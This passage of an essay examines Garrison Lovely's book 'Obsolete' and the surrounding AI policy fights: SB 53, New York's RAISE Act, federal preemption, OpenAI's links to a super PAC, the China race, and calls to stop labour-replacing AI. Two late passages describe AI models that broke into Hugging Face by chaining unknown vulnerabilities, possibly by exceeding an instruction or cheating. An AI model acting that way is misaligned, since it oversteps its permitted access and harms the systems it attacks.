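The cut to whistleblower protection may matter most. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, warns that catching a company in breach would depend almost entirely on insiders speaking up. Newsom's own experts had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, but the San Francisco Public Press reports that the final amendments restricted who qualifies and which problems they can report. Transformer did see an indirect benefit, since published safety policies could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits.

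SB 53 also casts doubt on Newsom's first reason for the veto. It applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations, so it leaves out smaller models too. The main change from the first bill was the burden on companies. That fits Lovely's view that the industry's resistance mattered, but it also fits the possibility that Newsom sincerely feared the first bill would slow innovation.

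Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, saying it would prefer a federal law but that AI would not wait for consensus in Washington. OpenAI and Meta were among the largest and loudest opponents, according to Government Technology. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that OpenAI told lawmakers they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to the state environmental law that many people blame for California's housing shortage. The New Republic reports that OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, for "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". When OpenAI's head of mission alignment publicly criticised the subpoenas, Lovely wrote that a surprising number of the company's staff had no idea what their leaders were doing "to kill regulation".

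New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that posed a catastrophic risk, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025). In December Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the text and substituted language nearly identical to SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. She signed the act on 19 December. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the result because it harmonised New York's rules with California's.

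### The attempt to override the states

That harmony weakens the industry's favourite complaint about state laws, that companies will face a "patchwork" of conflicting rules. This is the main argument for preemption, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. Supporters said it would give Congress time to write a national framework. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* recounts.

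House Republicans tried again that November and considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that warns against overriding state AI laws. A draft executive order leaked at about the same time. Reason (2025) reports that the draft would have created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld federal broadband money from states that defied the president's AI plans. President Trump signed a similar order in December.

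In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a House bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and the courts were hearing a dispute over Colorado's AI law. EPIC argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on 29 November. Congress could, but as of the end of 2026 it has not overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

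### Who speaks for Leading the Future

The industry has also tried to change who sits in Congress. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. One of its main targets was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Lovely is not neutral here, and Bores has endorsed his book. On 10 September 2026, Lovely argued in Obsolete that OpenAI bears responsibility for the group, regardless of what the company says.

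His case starts with the undisputed $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future. Brockman had told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which makes them hard to treat as purely personal. The case also rests on the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist. The Wall Street Journal reported that he took part in the early conversations about the need for such a group, and WIRED reported that he "helped set up" Leading the Future. Lehane says he is no longer involved.

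Lovely also describes Fairshake, an earlier super PAC that Lehane helped create for the cryptocurrency industry. It attacked politicians on whatever subject would hurt them most and never mentioned crypto. Its main spokesman, Josh Vlasto, now co-leads Leading the Future. This history shows where the method came from, but it is little evidence of who gives the orders today. Lovely quotes Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, who understood that Lehane could shut the group down and invited people to correct him. "No one corrected him", Lovely writes, but silence on social media is poor evidence that Page was right.

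Lovely is more persuasive about how Washington sees Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" when describing what the group wants, because OpenAI's executives fund it. If Kasten is right, the group affects OpenAI's influence in Congress even if nobody at the company gives it instructions.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, says that OpenAI has never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". It also condemns astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a popular one. Days later Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister nonprofit, admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X, including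 "John Doomer", which had posed as a violent opponent of AI.

The best evidence against the denial is in Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told its reporters by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say" through the two men who run Leading the Future. OpenAI and the super PAC denied that any company money had gone to either group. Leamer may have been referring loosely to Brockman when he named OpenAI, and no published record settles whether the company contributed. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane chose Vlasto, and neither organisation denied this when asked.

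The donation, Lehane's early advice and the personal links to Fairshake are well documented. The claim that Lehane or Brockman could stop the group's dirty tricks is an inference, and so is Lovely's claim that OpenAI's leaders are deliberately "putting layers between the company and dirty tricks". His broadest conclusion, that they want to kill regulation "using any means necessary", goes too far. By June OpenAI had dropped its support for an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. It also suggested SB 53 and the RAISE Act as models for federal law. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI can easily live with these laws, and that it had asked Newsom to treat it as compliant with California's rules because it had signed a European code.

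In 2025 the super PAC Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for preemption. Soon after OpenAI changed course, they endorsed state laws, including the RAISE Act, even though Leading the Future had spent millions opposing the act's author. OpenAI's influence would explain this, but OpenAI is not the only large donor. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and the super PAC kept backing candidates who opposed strict regulation. The spending seems to have had little effect. After the November 2026 midterms, Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well, although AI seemed to decide few races.

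Lovely thinks OpenAI distances itself from the super PAC mainly for the benefit of its own employees. AI researchers are scarce, so they can put pressure on their employers. In May, when Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise over something other than pay, he described AI workers' power as "near its peak". Transformer's reporting supports him. OpenAI employees challenged Lehane at a tense meeting in May, and soon afterwards the company issued the statement distancing itself from the super PAC. It also changed its position on Illinois after staff complained. In both cases employees changed what OpenAI said or endorsed, but they did not get Brockman's money back. Lovely also believes that fear of its staff made OpenAI relatively open about the Hugging Face attack. That is a guess, and a break-in at another company would have been hard to hide anyway.

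### The race with China

Build American AI's other campaign in 2026 paid influencers to warn Americans about Chinese AI. A marketing agency offered $5,000 for one TikTok video, according to a WIRED investigation that Lovely cites. The threat of Chinese AI is probably the argument against regulating AI that politicians hear most often, and Lovely had been writing about it since November 2024. That month the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

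Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* looks for the evidence behind that statement in the commission's 793-page report. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the sections recommending that the United States build it. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set a target for the industry's size only slightly above ordinary market forecasts, which suggests industrial policy more than a race to superintelligence. The report also contained basic mistakes, such as calling OpenAI "a closed model". Lovely compared it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that turned out not to exist.

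He did not claim that China had no such programme. Commenting on a forum as garrison, he conceded that the 2017 plan was not the best guide to China's intentions and that he needed to do more research. He also distinguished between a state racing to AGI and Chinese companies following American companies that are racing to it, a distinction the hawks tend to blur. Some of his evidence was weaker than it looked. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had cited Steve Hsu, a physicist and long-time China hawk, as reporting after meetings in China that there was no race. Hsu then clarified that government and industry there do coordinate to stay at the frontier of AI.

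Gwern's own argument applies whatever China intends. If the United States reached AGI a year or two ahead, China would see that it was possible and start its own crash programme. The Americans would then have to decide what to do with their brief lead. Sabotage and air strikes would risk war, while just enjoying the economic growth would let China catch up. Gwern asked the race's advocates what the point of winning would be if they had no idea what to do next.

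In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on key tests at about one twenty-seventh of the price. Many investors took it as proof that China had caught up, and Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in a day. Lovely's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever Reach Profitability* argued that R1 was mostly a commercial problem for American labs. Researchers at those labs told him that the efficiency gains were in line with normal progress. If so, the labs had been earning comfortable margins that a price war would now destroy, and the "secret sauce" behind a leading model would not stay secret for long. That is a problem for anyone trying to win an AI race, because each expensive advance also shows competitors what to copy.

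The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, offers a good reply on the hawks' side. It argues that American limits on chip exports are what hold China back, and that without them Chinese companies would buy tens of millions of advanced chips and soon overtake the United States, helped by looser regulation and fewer limits on energy. Lovely's evidence about official intentions doesn't refute this, since companies can overtake a rival without any national plan for AGI. But this is an argument for controlling chips, and a weak one against SB 53, which requires the largest companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents. Amodei has supported both policies.

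Governments have moved towards competing on AI. The Paris summit of February 2025 shifted the focus of international meetings from safety to adoption, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration then called it "imperative" to win the AI race, as America had won the space race. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare object that the space race had a clear finish, planting a flag on the Moon, while the AI race has none. They accept that being ahead brings some benefit, but see no reason why it should exempt AI from the cost-benefit analysis applied to every other technology.

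## Why Lovely says the race to replace human labour should be stopped

Lovely thinks the AI race would be a mistake even for the country that won it, because winning would mean building a machine that makes human workers unnecessary. This is the subject of his book *Obsolete*, which draws on hundreds of conversations with researchers, advocates and industry insiders. He believes almost nobody wants such a machine, and that people let the companies continue because they haven't noticed, doubt it will work or assume nobody can stop it.

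### A machine that produces labour

Lovely begins the argument in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* by describing AGI in terms of what it would do, because the usual term suggests an artificial mind and invites disputes about whether computers can think. Tractors and looms let owners replace some workers with capital, but only up to a point, because the economy still needed people, who take a long time to raise and educate. A machine that could do any job would remove that limit, since an owner who wanted more labour could buy it.

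Lovely calls the effort to build this machine the Obsoleting Project. It includes the AI labs and suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia, and he accepts that some participants don't believe it will succeed. He describes it as an "inequality engine" because he expects the gains to go to the developers, owners of capital and the countries rich enough to take part.

The labs' leaders often describe a gentler future in which AI helps people work or new jobs replace the old ones. Lovely dismisses this as "bromides" and points to OpenAI's own definition of AGI. This supports his view of the company's aim, but it covers only most economically valuable work, which leaves the effect on wages open. People might keep the remaining work and earn more for it, because everything else would depend on them. Wages would collapse only if machines could do nearly everything, cheaply and in enormous numbers.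 In Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the podcast's host Patrick McKenzie, who writes about software and finance, wasn't sure he accepted the idea of a machine that makes labour and preferred to say that you turn a crank and cognition comes out.

### AI reform and the Alignment Polycrisis

The book adds a fourth position, AI reform, to the safety, ethics and booster camps described in the 2024 Jacobin essay. Lovely thinks deep learning is an incredible technology that the wrong people are directing towards the wrong goals. He therefore disagrees both with sceptics who deny its potential and with the AI safety community, which he thinks relies too heavily on technical solutions.

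Lovely would like more tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He also admires a project by Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy analyst who used Anthropic's Claude Code to build searchable databases of federal labour-board records. These databases can help people organise their workplaces.

Much of the reform Lovely wants is ordinary regulation. He told McKenzie, citing Mark MacCarthy's book *Regulating Digital Industries*, that for almost 150 years the United States set up expert agencies to manage new industries such as railways, radio and drugs. Software arrived in the 1970s, just as the push for deregulation began. McKenzie doubted that Washington still had the competence, and complained that many people who want to regulate technology companies really want a hammer to hit them with. Lovely replied that the politicians who regulated nuclear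 power hadn't understood fission very well either, but had called in experts.

Lovely's The Alignment Polycrisis criticizes how AI safety defines its main problem and divides alignment into four layers. Technical alignment means getting a machine to do what people want, and normative alignment means wanting the right things. The third layer is economic, since unregulated companies will do whatever amount of alignment helps them compete. A lab has good reason to build a model that obeys paying customers and much less reason to spend money protecting everyone else. The fourth is geopolitical, since each country's fear of a foreign rival makes it hurry, which gives the other reason for the same fear.

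Lovely concludes that solving the alignment problem is "neither necessary nor sufficient". He argues convincingly that it isn't sufficient, because a perfectly obedient machine could still put everyone out of work, and a dictator could own one. He also argues that it isn't necessary if people can avoid the danger by never building the machine. But this is true only while everyone, everywhere, refrains from building it, because anyone who eventually did would need to align it. Lovely also exaggerates his distance from the AI safety movement, many of whose supporters fought for legislation such as SB 1047.

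### From a pause button to a stop

For most of the time he was writing the book, Lovely's main recommendation was to "build a pause button", or prepare ways to halt AI development in case the world needed them. In a July 2026 statement, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, Lovely welcomed the statement but said it didn't go far enough.

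Lovely had liked the pause button because even people who saw no danger yet could hardly object to it. He changed his mind after renaming the industry. Once he thought of it as a project to make people obsolete, preparing for a possible pause seemed ridiculous to him. He also admits that he had been trying not to look naive to "Very Serious People".

The stop Lovely proposes need not be permanent. *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* introduces his August 2026 essay for TIME, which argues that nobody should pursue universal labour-replacing machines any further without strong public support and a scientific consensus on safety. The main difference from a pause button is that the burden of proof falls on the labs. They would have to stop until they had persuaded the public and shown that the machine was safe, rather than carry on until somebody showed that the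 danger was too great.

The two conditions match his two complaints about the project, that it is dangerous and that it is democratically illegitimate. He argues that building such a machine anywhere would affect the whole species irreversibly, so everyone should have a say. The complaint about legitimacy would apply even if the machines turned out to be safe.

Lovely is less convincing about what the public wants. He calls stopping "nearly universally appealing", but his July post cites no poll. He also told McKenzie that people who use AI tend to say it improves their own lives but view its effect on the world negatively. People who hold both opinions might prefer strict rules to a halt.

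The Nuclear Freeze, an American mass movement of the early 1980s, helped Lovely persuade himself that the race could be stopped. The movement wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In his final chapter, Lovely credits it with changing President Ronald Reagan's approach to arms control. It is an encouraging precedent for putting public pressure on an unsympathetic government. But the superpowers never adopted the proposed freeze, and Reagan needed a willing partner in Mikhail Gorbachev. The governments also owned the missiles, whereas the most capable AI models belong to private companies, one of which has 900 million weekly users.

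The July post calls on people to organise but doesn't explain who would enforce a stop. The podcast Clearer Thinking raises several possible tools, including chip tracking, limits on training, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China, and asks whether they could provide more time. A stop would need much the same tools as a pause, so the employees' request conflicts less with Lovely's demand than he suggests and could be the first step towards it.

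Lovely answers people who think a stop is impossible by saying that the industry has convinced itself and much of Washington that human obsolescence is inevitable. He concedes that the unprecedented amount of money involved makes the project look unstoppable. But the money also makes the project easier to detect, since inspectors would find a giant data centre more easily than a small laboratory. That advantage shrinks if competitors can copy expensive advances cheaply, as DeepSeek did.

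### Whether progress has stalled

Stopping the race would be much less urgent if AI had stopped improving. In January 2025 Lovely argued in TIME that AI was still progressing but that the progress had become invisible. Some commentators had believed in 2024 that AI was no longer improving. In July of that year Ed Zitron, a blogger and public relations consultant, wrote that generative AI was peaking, if it hadn't already peaked, and could not do much more than it was doing.

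McKenzie told Lovely that models had taken over the writing of code, a skill for which companies had paid some people $600,000 a year, and that the best software architects no longer looked at the code their models produced. The models that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions, finding several previously unknown vulnerabilities and combining them to break in.

Fast progress doesn't show when a machine will be able to do every job. In his announcement of the book, Lovely comes closest to setting a deadline when he discusses the "Class of 2034", the children born in 2012, when deep learning started to work well. He asks what jobs will be left when they finish college, but he doesn't give a probability for any answer.

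Lovely called the Hugging Face attack the clearest warning shot so far, but wanted to know how OpenAI had prompted the models. That would help to show whether the models had taken an instruction to demonstrate their hacking skills too far or had cheated in a new and riskier way.

There is a case for caution even if disaster seems unlikely. McKenzie, who sympathises with the technology industry, says his worry about extinction from AI is "slightly more than zero", much like his worry about nuclear war. He would still spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, at least a thousand times what he thinks the world spends now.

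### The argument over the bubble

Zitron also expects the industry to run out of money. He first argued that AI is a bubble in March 2024, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. His central claim was that the labs lose money even on their paying customers. A company can eventually grow enough to cover the fixed cost of training new models only if customers pay more than they cost to serve. Otherwise, growth brings it closer to bankruptcy.

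In June 2026 somebody leaked OpenAI's audited accounts to Zitron. Lovely pointed out in *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* that they contradicted Zitron. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent $2.65 billion serving its customers, a gross margin of 28 per cent. In 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion and serving customers cost $7.5 billion, a margin of 43 per cent. The research group Epoch AI separately estimated a gross margin of about 30 per cent for GPT-5.

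In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, Zitron pointed to OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion and wrote that he was not sure how the company could become sustainable. Much of that loss reflected accounting changes in the year of OpenAI's conversion, but the operating loss was still $20.9 billion, and research and development alone cost $19.2 billion.

Even without any research spending, OpenAI would have lost about 13 cents on every dollar of revenue in 2025, because sales, marketing and administration cost more than its gross profit. Customers who are profitable to serve can still cost too much to win, which Lovely does not address in his post. However, the equivalent loss in 2024 was 26 cents, so the trend favours his argument.

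Zitron's claim was once true of Anthropic too. The investor Tomasz Tunguz writes that Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2024, but that its gross margin rose to between 40 and 50 per cent in 2025.

Lovely noted that OpenAI expected to lose $115 billion before making a profit, nearly four times as much as Uber, the previous record holder, and that it might never become profitable. The potential gains and losses have both grown since then. Sacra, an investment-research site, reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion in the first half of 2026. It also cites a Financial Times report from September that the company expected to burn through $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Zitron puts its operating margin for the first quarter at minus 122 per cent.

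Investors may refuse to keep funding the race to replace human labour, but Lovely advises against counting on it. He is probably right, because even if a crash ruined companies, people would still know how to build the technology.

The writer Cory Doctorow, another left-wing critic of the industry, thinks the only solution is to pop the bubble and salvage what is useful, according to Salon (2026). He fears the "reverse centaur", a worker who serves a machine instead of using one, and he sees the beginnings of this in how Uber and Amazon use algorithms. A company can do this with mediocre AI, so Doctorow has reason to fight the industry whether or not AGI is possible.

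Lovely believes that dislike of Sam Altman and Elon Musk has led many people on the left to underestimate AI. He asks them to separate the question of whether AI works from the question of whether it is good for the world. More recently, he has answered the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by citing research in which people who saw arguments about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about existing harms. He acknowledges that Congress is more constrained than the people surveyed, because its time and political capital are limited.

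### What AI has done to jobs so far

Employment studies published in 2026 have mixed results on whether AI is already reducing young people's employment. Companies can make the effect harder to measure by blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Jon Bateman, who hosts a Carnegie Endowment podcast, raised this possibility of "AI washing". He also found it curious that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei voice more extreme worries about jobs than some people on the left.

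Software is the most useful case because the change has gone furthest there. McKenzie built a video game using models to do most of the coding. He still made many of the important engineering decisions, and the models were not very good at judging whether the game was fun. He says that engineers have kept their jobs, but that typing code is no longer central to the work.

Christopher Webb describes a less comfortable version in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a review of Lovely's book. A friend of Webb's, also a software engineer, dreads colleagues asking why he doesn't just give a problem to Claude, which usually solves it within minutes. He doesn't mind having the solution, but it bothers him that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority.

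Both stories are consistent with Lovely's prediction, but also with a long period in which people keep finding other work. His case doesn't depend on mass unemployment today, because it concerns a machine that could take the new jobs as well. Waiting for proof would be risky for workers, since threatening to strike gives them no leverage once employers don't need them.

### Reception and objections

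Webb found the book useful and its proposals sensible, and noted that Lovely studies obsolescence as a problem of political economy rather than from the perspective of workers. Publishers Weekly called the book "disquieting". Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton and is an editor at large of Compact, called it "easily the most important book in the world right now". Conti is a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and the titles of his essays on the subject mention human achievement and vocation, not wages. The economist Daron Acemoglu agreed that Silicon Valley's choices should worry people. Lovely and his publisher, OR Books, picked most of these quotations for publicity, so they are better evidence of the range of his admirers than of the book's general reception.

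McKenzie doubts that anyone can still turn AI off, and thinks trying would do harm. He argues that nobody abandoned medicine because of thalidomide, but a few accidents more or less ended nuclear energy, and humanity is worse off for it. He also gives an example of AI's benefits that should appeal to the left. He used to write letters for people in disputes with their banks, because a professional letter citing the right regulation often gets results, and AI can now write one for anybody.

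Lovely answered that a society may decide to prohibit an industry whose product is inherently harmful, such as tobacco or fossil fuels. McKenzie was open to prohibiting tobacco, which no reform can make safe, but objected to stifling something as useful as AI. Lovely's better reply was that he wants to stop only the attempt to build a universal replacement for labour, and wants more tools such as AlphaFold.

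That reply depends on drawing a line between the two, which is difficult. McKenzie pointed out that a machine that predicts how proteins behave could also help someone make a biological weapon. Bruenig's databases raise the opposite problem, because he built them with a product from one of the labs Lovely wants to stop. If a stop only froze development, people would give up future tools but could keep the ones they have, though they might lose those too if it put the labs out of business.

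An essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank at Stanford, names Lovely as one of the prophets who reduce the argument to a choice between machines and humans. It calls that choice misleading because AI is already widely used and its meaning will depend on the uses people design. Lovely would accept much of this about today's tools, but he objects that the public has no comparable say in whether a few companies build a machine that could do everyone's job.

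Lovely wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that his "wildest dream" was for *Obsolete* to have the kind of influence that Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had on environmentalism and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* had on consumer safety. Carson's book helped bring about a ban on the pesticide DDT, and Nader's helped bring in federal safety standards for cars, but farmers kept using other pesticides and manufacturers kept selling cars. AI reform would also leave plenty of AI in use, but Lovely would forbid the product that the leading labs have raised their money to build.
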